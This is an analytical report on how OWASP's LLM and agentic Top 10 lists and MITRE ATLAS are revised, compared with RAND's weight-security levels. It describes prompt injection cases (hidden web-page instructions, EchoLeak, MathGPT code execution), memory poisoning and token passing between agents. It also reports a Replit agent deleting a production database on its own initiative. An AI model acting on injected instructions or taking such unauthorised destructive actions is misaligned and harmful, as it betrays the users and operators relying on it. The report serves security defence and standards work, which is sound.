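# How Fast AI Agent Threat Catalogs and Graded Security Standards Are Revised, and Whether Application Security Belongs in Weight-Security Levels

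## Threat catalogs, graded standards and the question between them

A threat catalog is a published list of attacks or risks, usually with suggested mitigations, and is not used to award a pass or grade. A graded standard sets out security requirements in ascending levels, which an assessor can use to measure a product or an organization. People who protect AI systems use both. OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, and MITRE, an American research organization, each publish a well-known catalog of attacks on AI. MITRE's is called ATLAS. RAND (2024), an American policy research institute, proposed five levels of security for protecting the most capable AI models against theft. OWASP and MITRE revise their catalogs far more often than standards bodies revise their standards, and this difference is relevant to what levels like RAND's should cover.

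### Weights, applications and agents

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, consists mostly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. In the most capable models, the weights fill terabytes of storage. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone with a copy of the weights avoids that expense, as well as the developer's filters and monitoring. They still need the model's architecture, which is the layout of its calculations, and enough computing power to run it. RAND estimated in 2024 that this computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

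An AI application is a product that uses a model, such as a chatbot or a tool that summarizes mail. Its users reach the model through an interface, without access to the weights. An agent is an AI system that produces text and also acts through tools, for instance by running code or sending messages. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) describes agents as goal-driven systems that can plan, act and coordinate whole workflows.

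In weight theft, the attacker wants the file and may get it by ordinary means, such as a stolen password or a forgotten backup on a badly guarded server. Leaks have the same result as thefts. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

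An attacker can manipulate a deployed agent without taking a copy of its weights. The attacker usually does this through prompt injection, which means placing text in a model's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. This works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it has to process as one stream of text, with no reliable marker to distinguish them. In the EchoLeak case, which Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite, hidden prompts caused an AI assistant to silently leak the victim's data.

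The damage differs too. An operator can repair a manipulated agent, or at least cut off its access to mail and files, and the harm depends on what the agent could reach. Nobody can recall stolen weights, and the thief gains all of the model's capabilities. Application security here means protecting deployed AI applications and agents, and what they can reach, against misuse and manipulation.

### Threats, controls, requirements and levels

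Four terms in security writing are easily confused, and software updates illustrate the differences. The *threat* is that an attacker exploits a known flaw on a machine whose owner has not installed the vendor's fix. The *control*, or safeguard, is installing updates promptly. A *requirement* is the control stated precisely enough for somebody to check it. A *level* is a set of such requirements, covering many threats, under a single grade. RAND's first three levels address the same threat with the same control but shorten the deadline. At the lowest level, staff install updates on company devices within two weeks of release, or within a month in difficult cases. The examples at the second level are seven days for personal devices and 21 days for production systems. At the third, critical security updates are installed on personal devices within two days and on production systems within seven.

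A threat catalog mostly describes threats and covers controls more loosely. Its most basic use is to give threats standard names. In OWASP's list for agents, ASI01 means "Agent Goal Hijack" and ASI06 means poisoning an agent's memory, which can change its behavior long after the first contact. A developer at one company and a tester at another can use these codes to refer to the same threats. A ten-entry list also helps a team that has time for only a few problems decide which to work on. Teams also use catalogs in threat modeling, where they go through a system part by part and work out which attacks could reach each part and what would stop them.

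Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that a Microsoft document on the failure modes of agents refers to OWASP's taxonomy of agent threats, and that an NVIDIA safety framework draws heavily on OWASP's guide to threat modeling. This is the project's own account of its influence, but it does show that other people use a catalog by borrowing its vocabulary and entries. OWASP's list of ten entries has no ascending levels and no test for a company to pass, though OWASP did launch an "Adoption Challenge" alongside it, with recognition and certification for organizations that put the list to use.

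Graded standards are for people who cannot inspect a system themselves. An assessor checks the requirements and reports a level, so a customer can compare two suppliers without seeing either one's network. A contract or law can name a level and leave the measures to the standard. The U.S. Department of Defense does this through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which applies to contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. Other standards of the type RAND mentions are FIPS 140-3, for the hardware and software modules that carry out encryption, and the ISA/IEC 62443 series, for industrial control systems.

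RAND observes that general frameworks, such as the Cybersecurity Framework of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), have moved away from levels and now guide each organization to define its own requirements. That suits organizations whose circumstances differ, but two organizations can then reach very different conclusions about what good security against the same attacker requires. Such differences are tolerable when a company bears its own losses, but much less so when a failure would harm the public. With a fixed list of measures, on the other hand, staff may focus on the list and neglect the particular weaknesses of their own system. RAND's levels are closer to the prescriptive approach, so a reader can look up what each level involves.

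### RAND's five levels

RAND set out the levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues. The report covers only frontier models, meaning models that match or exceed the most capable of their time, and only the theft, copying or mimicry of their weights. It excludes the confidentiality of the architecture, training data and source code. It also excludes a model's integrity (whether someone has tampered with it), its availability, misuse of legitimate interfaces, and plans for limiting the harm after a theft.

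The focus on protecting weights is partly practical. An engineer can remember an architecture and take it elsewhere, and much training data comes from public sources. Weights are huge, and few people who work with a model need to read all of them directly, so a developer can put them behind an interface that resists copying.

From the literature and interviews with 32 experts, the authors compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. A vector made the list if there was evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that are not public. The vectors fall into nine categories:

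- running unauthorized code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- nontrivial access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- unauthorized physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

Most of this would be familiar to a bank or a defense contractor. Only five of the 38 vectors are in the AI-specific category.

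RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class includes the capacities of the classes below it, and each has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5.

| Attacker class | Typical operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely to thwart amateur attempts |
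| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: likely to thwart most such efforts |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | SL3: likely to thwart syndicates or insiders |
| OC4: leading cyber-capable institutions, standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4: likely to thwart most such operations |
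| OC5: top cyber-capable institutions, top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most such operations |

The third class puts disgruntled researchers and criminal gangs together, though they have little in common. RAND groups them because a robust defense against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap.

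Nevo and colleagues use scores to assign defenses to security levels. For each attack vector and attacker class, the score is a rough average of expert opinion on how likely one operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, and a 5 means more than 80 percent. A defense against a vector then goes into the lowest level whose attackers score above 1. For example, model distillation, in which an attacker sends a model many queries and trains an imitation on the answers, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 and 2 for OC3. Under the rule, defenses against it should begin at SL3, where RAND places both the blocking of suspected distillation queries and a limit on how fast any one set of credentials can query the model. The rule was only a starting point, and Nevo and colleagues adjusted the result over repeated consultations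 with the experts.

The levels are cumulative, so an organization at SL4 has also implemented everything in SL1 to SL3. The upper levels rely heavily on redundancy, with two independent layers of defense at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach for anyone and thought that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would already be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

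In form, this is a graded standard, with ascending levels and a list of measures for each, some of them specific down to the number of days or the size of the security team. RAND, however, calls the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and no assessor certifies anyone at SL3. But RAND also offers the levels as a rough blueprint for the voluntary policies in which AI companies tie their security to the capabilities of their models, and a level that a company has promised to meet functions much like a standard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the framework beyond weights, using the same attacker classes to grade the protection of the design know-how behind AI models.

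### Where deployed applications come in

RAND took applications into account. The five environments that the levels are meant to protect are deployment through a public interface, training, research, internal use and installation at another organization. RAND leaves out some attacks that it considers less likely to be part of a theft. Its two examples are the poisoning of training data and "prompt injection unrelated to code execution".

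RAND's list does include prompt injection that leads to code execution, as one of the five AI-specific vectors. One of RAND's cases is MathGPT, an application that used GPT-3 to turn users' questions into Python code. An attacker worded the input so that the model produced code that gave access to the application's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and keys. Another case is a flaw that NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to test them, found in LangChain, a common framework for building applications on language models. An attacker who can run code inside a developer's systems may be able to work from there toward the weights.

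Whether an attack falls within RAND's list therefore depends on what it leads to rather than where it enters. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a web page that an agent will read. If the instructions make the agent run the attacker's code on its developer's servers, the attack is within the list. If they make the agent forward a customer's mail, the attack is outside it, even though the technique and the weakness in the model may be identical.

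The defensive measures are less clear-cut than the scope boundary. Nevo and colleagues give prompt-triggered code execution a 2 even for amateurs and a 4 for the three strongest classes of attacker, so the scoring rule alone would put a defense into SL1. But the first measures aimed at the model's input appear only in SL2, which calls for a secret text that the developer adds ahead of each user's prompt and for training on examples of known attacks. SL3 adds a separate component that detects and blocks adversarial inputs. It also calls for monitoring and blocking injection attempts, "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and queries about dangerous content. That last item is hard to connect with weight theft and looks much more like protection against the misuse of a legitimate interface, which the stated scope excludes. SL4 extends the screening to the model's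 outputs.

RAND considers defenses specific to AI nascent and less reliable than most other defenses, and it expects its recommendations on them "to change rapidly over the coming years". The table of scores also flags seven of the 38 attack vectors as ones that could change very quickly: social engineering, password cracking, and all five AI-specific vectors.

Threats to AI applications and agents may change faster than anyone can rewrite a set of security levels. If they do, should the levels leave application security out?

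## How OWASP revises its lists for LLM applications and agents

OWASP keeps two lists of ten risks for AI systems. The Top 10 for LLM Applications dates from 2023 and covers products built on a large language model (LLM). The Top 10 for Agentic Applications dates from December 2025 and covers agents. Volunteers in OWASP's GenAI Security Project write both lists, and the project also publishes longer guides to the same subjects. Between editions of the LLM list, the order, names and boundaries of the entries have changed more than the risks themselves. This matters because one argument against putting application security into a graded standard is that the threats change too fast.

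### Releases since 2023

| Date | Document | Place in the series |
|---|---|---|
| August 1, 2023 | Top 10 for LLM Applications, version 1.0 | First edition |
| October 18, 2023 | Top 10 for LLM Applications, version 1.1 | Clarified text of the first edition |
| November 19, 2024 | Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025 | Second edition |
| By December 2025 | Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations | First guide in a series on threats to agents |
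| By December 2025 | The State of Agentic Security and Governance 1.0 | First version |
| By December 2025 | A Practical Guide to Securing Agentic Applications | First version |
| December 10, 2025 | Top 10 for Agentic Applications | First edition |
| By July 2026 | The State of Agentic AI Security and Governance | Probably a second version |
| August 3, 2026 | Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 | Third edition |
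| November 10, 2026 | Securing Agentic Applications V2 | Second version |

When OWASP (2025) announced the agentic list, it named the three guides marked "by December 2025" as existing work but did not date them. OWASP listed the governance report among its new publications again in July 2026, which suggests a second version. OWASP (2026) gives August 3 as the release date of the newest LLM list, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) gives August 4. OWASP (2026) did not issue its press release, which also reported 10,000 downloads within 48 hours, until September 2.

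The year in an edition's name does not reliably show when it was released. The 2025 LLM list came out in November 2024 and remained the latest edition until August 2026. On the day the agentic list came out in December 2025, some of its contributors were already calling it the 2026 list.

No second edition of the agentic list had appeared by November 10, 2026. In August, CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, a vendor's guide, still described the first edition as current. Neither OWASP's September press release nor its page for *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (2026) mentions a successor. The page does advertise an agentic security summit in London on December 9, a day short of a year after the first edition came out.

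### From first proposals to a finished edition

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means* (2023), Steve Wilson, then chief product officer at Contrast Security, wrote version 0.1 of the LLM list alone over a weekend in the spring of 2023 because he could find no comprehensive resource on the subject. OWASP approved the project in May. Five weeks after the project's launch, the group released version 0.5, which improved half of Wilson's entries and replaced the other half. By then, OWASP (2023) reported, more than 370 experts had joined, and over 100 were actively contributing. The slides for version 1.0 are dated August 1 (OWASP, 2023).

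Version 1.1 followed in October. OWASP's *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* (2023) reports that the group dealt with 35 community suggestions, updated the examples, and clarified the differences between risks that readers might confuse. The group also added the first diagram of a typical LLM application and its risks. These changes were maintenance of the text and would not have required anyone to redesign a security program.

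For the second edition the group planned a longer procedure, and OWASP (2024) published the timetable in April 2024:

1. From April 15 to 30, members vote on the existing entries. The organizers publish the results in early May.
2. From May 15 to June 15, members propose new entries.
3. In the second half of June, members vote on the proposals. The organizers collate and publish the votes by mid-July.
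4. By August 1, the group merges overlapping candidates and cuts down the list.
5. During August, it analyzes data and holds a vote on the ranking.
6. In September, editors clean up the entries, and then work on the layout and the announcement.
7. On October 1, the group publishes the edition.

This plan allots most of the time to proposals, votes and selection, and only two weeks to cleaning up the text. The first stages ran on schedule, and in July OWASP (2024) told newsletter readers that both rounds of voting on entries were complete. The later stages ran late. On October 8, a week after the planned release, OWASP was still asking members by newsletter to vote. The edition appeared on November 19, seven weeks late and about seven months after the first vote opened.

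The core team for that edition had sixteen people, with separate leads for the entries, feedback and the method of gathering data. Anyone could join the wider project, but many participants work for companies that sell defenses against the risks on the list. OWASP (2024) announced eleven inaugural sponsors with the edition, including Lakera, HiddenLayer and Prompt Security, whose head, Itamar Golan, was also on the core team. The vote measures the opinion of a security industry that has a commercial interest in some of the answers. None of this shows that anyone skewed the ranking, and people who sell defenses do see a lot of attacks.

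The agentic list took longer than either of the first two LLM editions. OWASP reports more than a year of research, review and refinement, with over 100 contributors, whereas version 1.0 of the LLM list took about three months from approval to release. A board of outside experts, with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, also evaluated the agentic draft. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, adds that Airbus, JPMorgan and the British financial regulator took part in a large public consultation. He co-leads the list, so this too is the project's own account. More review has made OWASP's procedure slower, but it remains informal, and the volunteers can decide when to start a new edition.

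### Votes and incidents in the 2026 ranking

Until 2026, the ranking was based on practitioners' judgment. In May 2024, OWASP's *Call for Data! Contribute Now to the Top 10 for LLM 2.0* (2024) asked the community for risk data. But Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that 2026 was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence the decisions.

The project gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built classifiers to sort the records into categories, and these identified 6,639 incidents with enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for 75 percent of the final ranking and the incident records for 25 percent.

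To illustrate such a weighting with invented numbers, suppose each risk gets two scores from 0 to 10, one from the voters and one based on the incident record. A risk with 10 from the voters and 0 from the record gets 7.5 overall. A risk with 6 from the voters and 9 from the record gets 6.75, so it still ranks lower, although it causes far more recorded incidents. Lower down, where the voters' scores are closer together, the record can reverse the order. A risk with 2 from the voters and 9 from the record gets 3.75, which puts it ahead of a risk with 4 from the voters and 1 from the record, which gets 3.25.

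The real list followed a similar pattern. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, and it stayed first, although Infosecurity Magazine reported that incident counts alone would have left it out of the top ten. Misinformation, false or misleading output that people or other systems act on, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record, and it rose from ninth place to seventh. The vote and the incident record gave similar rankings to excessive agency, where a model has more permissions or autonomy than its task needs, and to sensitive information disclosure. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, and sensitive information disclosure stayed second.

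OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes its explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti, which sells application testing, goes further in its post *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), concluding that the low count means the defenses are working.

That is plausible, but the counts cannot confirm it. They would be just as low if victims did not report attacks, if attackers found easier ways in, or if the classifiers labeled injection attacks by their consequences. When hidden text makes an agent forward a customer's mail, the incident fits prompt injection, excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure about equally well, so whoever builds the classifier has to choose where it goes. A weakness in one company's private chatbot may also never appear in a public vulnerability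 database.

OWASP also interprets the counts differently from entry to entry. It takes few incidents of prompt injection as a sign of strong defense, and many incidents of misinformation as a sign that practitioners underrate the risk. Advait Patel, a security engineer who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the record reflects what has caused harm. That explains why the two disagree, but not which to believe in a given case. OWASP instead applies a fixed rule, giving the vote 75% of the weight and the record 25%. Its reason, as quoted in Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, is that "one noisy year of data does not get to overturn the judgment" of practitioners. ReversingLabs reports that this weighting determined every final rank. So prompt injection kept first place because the votes weigh more, and OWASP uses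 the defense effect to justify the result.

A record of past incidents is also of little help with attacks that nobody has used yet, so their ranking depends entirely on the vote. People who write requirements should be careful with ranks, because a risk can move several places when the method changes, voters change their minds or one year is unusual. The attack itself has not necessarily become more or less dangerous to a particular system in any of these cases.

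### What changed between the editions

The three columns below follow Snyk's *Addressing risks in the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* for 2023, Sotiropoulos for 2025 and Invicti for 2026.

| Number | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection |
| LLM02 | Insecure Output Handling | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
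| LLM03 | Training Data Poisoning | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency |
| LLM04 | Model Denial of Service | Data and Model Poisoning | Supply Chain |
| LLM05 | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning |
| LLM06 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Excessive Agency | Unbounded Consumption |
| LLM07 | Insecure Plugin Design | System Prompt Leakage | Misinformation |
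| LLM08 | Excessive Agency | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Hidden Context Exposure |
| LLM09 | Overreliance | Misinformation | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| LLM10 | Model Theft | Unbounded Consumption | Improper Output Handling |

OWASP added two entries in the 2025 edition. System Prompt Leakage concerns the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model, which many developers had assumed stayed secret until real incidents showed otherwise. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which an application finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. The application finds the documents using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Retrieval-augmented generation had become common by 2024, and the community had asked for guidance on it.

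Insecure Plugin Design and Model Theft lost their separate entries, though Sotiropoulos's summary of the 2025 edition still mentions plugins under Excessive Agency, as one of the ways a model gains the power to act. Other entries were broadened and renamed. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* matches Overreliance with Misinformation, and Denial of Service with Unbounded Consumption. Denial of service means overloading a system so that others cannot use it, while Unbounded Consumption also includes running up the operator's bill.

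The 2026 edition covers the same ten subjects as its predecessor, but only the first two kept their numbers. OWASP renamed System Prompt Leakage to Hidden Context Exposure and widened it to include anything the model sees and the user does not, such as tool descriptions and policy texts that the application retrieves. Prompt Injection now includes instructions hidden in images or audio, and Data and Model Poisoning now covers attacks on fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a finished model to a task. Improper Output Handling fell the furthest, from fifth place to tenth, although its scope grew. Akamai, another security vendor, calls the edition "more evolution than revolution", which seems right for the list of subjects.

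The advice changed more than the topics did. Wilson told ReversingLabs that in 2023 prompt injection had seemed comparable to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Careful programmers can largely prevent SQL injection, and the community once expected the same of prompt injection but no longer does. The 2026 edition opens with the advice "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled", and tells developers to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when an attacker succeeds. For excessive agency, this means giving a model fewer tools, with fewer functions and narrower permissions. For unbounded consumption, it means spending caps and automatic cut-offs, because limiting the number of requests does little when a single request can set off hours of computation.

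Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that makes login software, approves of this advice because it moves the problem to something security teams control. Nobody can guarantee how a model will respond to an attack, but a permission either allows an action or doesn't. Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, agrees in principle but expects the industry to draw the wrong conclusion and put its agents behind one approval step after another. He argues that nobody can inspect an agent's behavior in advance because it differs on every run, so developers would do better to build systems that detect failures quickly and adapt. His objection is stronger against long lists of approval steps than against limits on what an agent can reach, which an assessor could check without predicting the agent's behavior.

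### The disappearance of Model Theft

Model Theft was the entry on the first LLM list closest to the subject of RAND's security levels. OWASP's *LLM10* defined it as unauthorized access to proprietary models and their exfiltration, or removal from the owner's systems. The attackers it named included advanced persistent threats, which are well-resourced groups that stay inside a network for a long time. The definition covered physical theft, copying, and the extraction of weights and parameters to create a functional equivalent. The entry was still in tenth place in version 1.1, which summarized the consequences as economic loss, lost competitive advantage and possible access to sensitive information (OWASP, 2023).

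The 2025 edition has no separate entry for model theft and covers it under Unbounded Consumption, alongside denial of service and excessive cost. *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?*, published by Trend Micro, one of the project's sponsors, mentions model theft as one result of uncontrolled inference under that edition. Inference is the ordinary running of a model to produce answers, and without a limit on it an attacker can collect the answers needed for distillation. The 2026 edition keeps model theft under the same entry. Infosecurity Magazine describes the entry as including the theft of intellectual property "through model cloning", and CyberSaint's summary uses the term "model extraction".

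The 2025 edition therefore still covers stealing a model by querying it, but no longer has a separate entry for copying the weights file from a server. OWASP's announcement of the edition gives no reason for the change. An obvious reason is that most readers of the list build applications on other people's models and have no weights of their own to protect.

The part that remained overlaps with RAND's levels only in the SL3 limit on query rates. OWASP advises nearly the same control, a quota on requests from a single source in a given time. RAND uses the limit to protect the weights, while OWASP mainly wants to protect the operator's service and budget. The threat of weight theft did not shrink when the entry disappeared in November 2024. The list has only ten places, so its editors must drop something whenever they add something, and a missing entry is weak evidence about the danger.

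### Numbers that change their meaning

In OWASP's 2023 list for LLM applications, LLM06 was Sensitive Information Disclosure. It became Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and Unbounded Consumption in August 2026. Different people in a company would deal with leaked data, excessive permissions and uncontrolled costs.

Suppose a supplier reports in July 2026 that testers found no problems under LLM06, after they examined what the model could do with its tools. A customer who looks up the code in September finds Unbounded Consumption and concludes that the supplier has its costs under control. The customer is wrong about both risks, even though the supplier's statement was true. The confusion would be worse in a contract, because a clause that requires protection against "LLM06", without a year, either changes its meaning with each edition or leaves the parties to argue about which edition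 they meant.

Respan, a vendor that wrote about the 2026 edition, also warns that the reshuffle creates a practical problem. Old numbers do stay in use. In July 2026, CrowdStrike's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications* still used the code LLM03 for Training Data Poisoning, which was correct only for the 2023 list. Some of OWASP's own pages were also out of date. In September 2026, six weeks after the renumbering, the discussion channels that OWASP listed for its volunteers still had the 2025 numbers, including one for "llm06-excessive-agency". In November, its website menu still offered the 2025 list as the newest.

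OWASP's full codes include the year, as in "LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling", so a citation that uses the full code keeps its meaning, though it will eventually point to an old edition. Citing an entry by name alone works better than citing the bare number, but only until OWASP renames the entry, as it did with System Prompt Leakage. OWASP already uses fixed editions when its own list refers to other organizations' documents. According to Invicti, the 2026 list replaces the links under each entry with a single appendix that maps all ten risks to nine other frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS, and states the version of each. Readers can rely on such a mapping, but somebody has to redo it whenever one of the nine frameworks changes.

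### Where the agentic list takes over

OWASP divides the subject between its two lists by the model's role. The LLM list covers models used as components inside an application. The project leads, quoted by Help Net Security, say the risk moves to the agentic list the moment "that model becomes an actor". They name three signs of an actor: tools it can call, memory it carries between sessions, and consequences it causes downstream.

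A chatbot that answers questions from a product manual is a component in this sense. If its developer lets it remember customers and issue refunds, it becomes an actor, perhaps with the same model weights. An ordinary product update can therefore turn an application from a component into an actor, and its security team then needs a second list.

The agentic list has ten categories, and the descriptions here condense those that Sotiropoulos gives.

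| Code | Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text replaces the agent's goal with the attacker's |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent inherits or passes on more authority than the task needs |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, prompt or outside agent brings in malicious behavior at run time |
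| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | False material in the agent's memory steers its later work |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Attackers forge, alter or replay messages between agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through a chain of connected agents |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve harmful actions because the agent sounds reliable |
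| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose |

Several of these resemble entries on the LLM list. Goal hijacking usually begins with prompt injection, and both lists have an entry for the supply chain. Others make sense only for agents. Sotiropoulos's example for ASI03 is a coding assistant that holds a powerful access token for GitHub, a service where developers store code. When the assistant hands a task to a less trusted agent, it passes on the token too, and an attacker who can send requests to the second agent can then make a private repository public.

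Some of OWASP's categories cover failures that can happen without an attacker. For ASI10, Sotiropoulos cites an agent at Replit, a company that makes programming tools, which invented a maintenance task for itself and deleted a production database. His example for ASI08 is a security agent that mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, causing other agents to shut down parts of the network. Each of RAND's levels is a defense against a class of attacker, so accidents like these don't fit naturally on that scale, no matter how quickly OWASP revises its list.

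Category names were still changing around the time of release. OWASP's December 2025 press release mentions "Agent Behavior Hijacking", and Sotiropoulos's slides from the following month use both "Agent Goal Hijack" and "Agent Behavior Hijack" for ASI01.

The two lists also overlap more than the distinction between component and actor suggests. Excessive Agency remains third on the LLM list, although it concerns models that can call tools. OWASP links the Excessive Agency and Unbounded Consumption entries to the agentic list and says that neither list is complete on its own. Because the lists are published on separate schedules, a new edition of one can leave the other's references out of date. Comparing the 2025 and 2026 editions of the LLM list also reveals no new subject, because OWASP put its ten categories for agents in a separate document.

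## How MITRE revises ATLAS

MITRE can revise entries in ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) one at a time, whereas OWASP replaces all ten of its entries at once. According to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the training company CyberDefenders, the catalog started in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, and MITRE relaunched it under its present name in 2021. MITRE modeled it on ATT&CK, its larger catalog of attacks on ordinary computer systems.

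### Entries with lasting identifiers

ATLAS has five kinds of entry. A tactic is an attacker's goal at some stage of an attack, such as gaining initial access to a system. A technique is a method of reaching that goal, and a sub-technique is a variant of the method. A mitigation is a defense against one or more techniques. A case study describes one attack step by step, including the technique used at each step.

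Every ATLAS entry has its own identifier. Prompt injection, for example, is AML.T0051, and a case study about backdoors in the AI models inside mobile apps is AML.CS0013. MITRE (2021) keeps the entries in a public repository, with schemas that define each type of entry and its identifier. Scripts combine the entries into one data file, and each release of that file has a version number. A security team can therefore cite a single technique or a whole release.

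In September 2025, MITRE renamed the technique "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation" and recorded this as an update to the existing entry, so a team that had cited the technique by its identifier could still find it. OWASP's LLM06, by contrast, has referred to a different risk in each of three editions.

ATLAS also has no fixed number of entries, so MITRE can add one without dropping another. OWASP no longer has a separate entry for model theft, but the May 2026 release of ATLAS still had two techniques for it. "Exfiltration via AI Inference API" covers extracting a model or its data through queries, and "Exfiltration via Cyber Means" covers taking files through an ordinary intrusion. RAND's levels mainly address the second kind of theft.

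### Releases and counts since 2021

MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists updates in 18 different months between June 2021 and October 2025, spaced one to seven months apart. The table shows the releases whose totals are known.

| Date | Data version | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 2.0.0 | 16 | 30 | 17 | None listed | 13 |
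| October 2021 | 2.2.0 | 16 | 30 | 17 | None listed | 15 |
| September 2025 | 5.0.0 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 5.1.0 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 2026.05 | 16 | 101 | About 69 | 35 | 57 |

The figures for 2021 come from two MITRE release notes, *June 2021* (2021) and *October 2021* (2021). For May 2026, the counts of tactics and techniques come from MITRE's data file (2026), while the count of case studies and the total of about 170 techniques and sub-techniques come from CyberDefenders. The number of mitigations comes from EC-Council, which certifies security professionals.

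The November 2025 figures are less certain because two sources assign them to different versions. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a vendor's guide, attributes them to version 5.1.0, citing MITRE's changelog. LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS* gives the same figures for version 5.4.0, released in February 2026. The figures fit 5.1.0 much better. Vectra AI reports that 5.1.0 added 18 techniques and six mitigations, which exactly accounts for the increase from 5.0.0, and that 5.4.0 then added more techniques.

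The case study numbers are also evidence against a total of 42 for February 2026. MITRE numbers case studies from zero, so the newest of the 15 in October 2021 was AML.CS0014. By February 2026 the numbering had reached AML.CS0051, which would be the 52nd case study. A total of 42 could be right only if MITRE had skipped or withdrawn ten numbers.

ATLAS gained 65 techniques and sub-techniques in the almost four years from October 2021 to September 2025, then about 58 in the next eight months. The number of tactics hardly changed. It went from 16 in 2021 to 15 in September 2025, then returned to 16 when the November release added Command and Control, which covers the ways an attacker communicates with a compromised system.

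### One batch of agent techniques

MITRE developed much of the September 2025 release with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. The release notes list 15 new entries from this work, seven techniques and eight sub-techniques. (Vectra AI counts 14 and dates them to October.) One technique, AI Agent Context Poisoning, has separate sub-techniques for poisoning an agent's long-term memory and for poisoning a single conversation thread. Others cover changing an agent's configuration, stealing the credentials stored in it, and sending data out through the agent's own tools. The new entries also include "triggered" prompt injection, which joins the existing direct and indirect variants.

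MITRE has automated part of the process from proposal to release. When a contributor uploads a case study, the ATLAS website checks that the file is in the required format. MITRE also runs automated tests on the data in its repository and generates from it the combined file that the website uses. These checks can catch a missing field or a malformed identifier, but a person still has to judge whether an attack is new and whether the evidence supports it. MITRE credits Zenity in the release notes but doesn't give the date Zenity submitted its material, so the notes don't show how long that judgment took.

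By February 2026, MITRE was already using several of these entries to describe attacks on a popular agent. OWASP's agentic list puts all memory and context poisoning in one category, ASI06. ATLAS's finer division suits people who write detection rules, because a poisoned memory and a poisoned conversation leave traces in different places.

### Labels for the strength of the evidence

Version 5.0.0 also introduced a maturity label for each technique. MITRE defines three:

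- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

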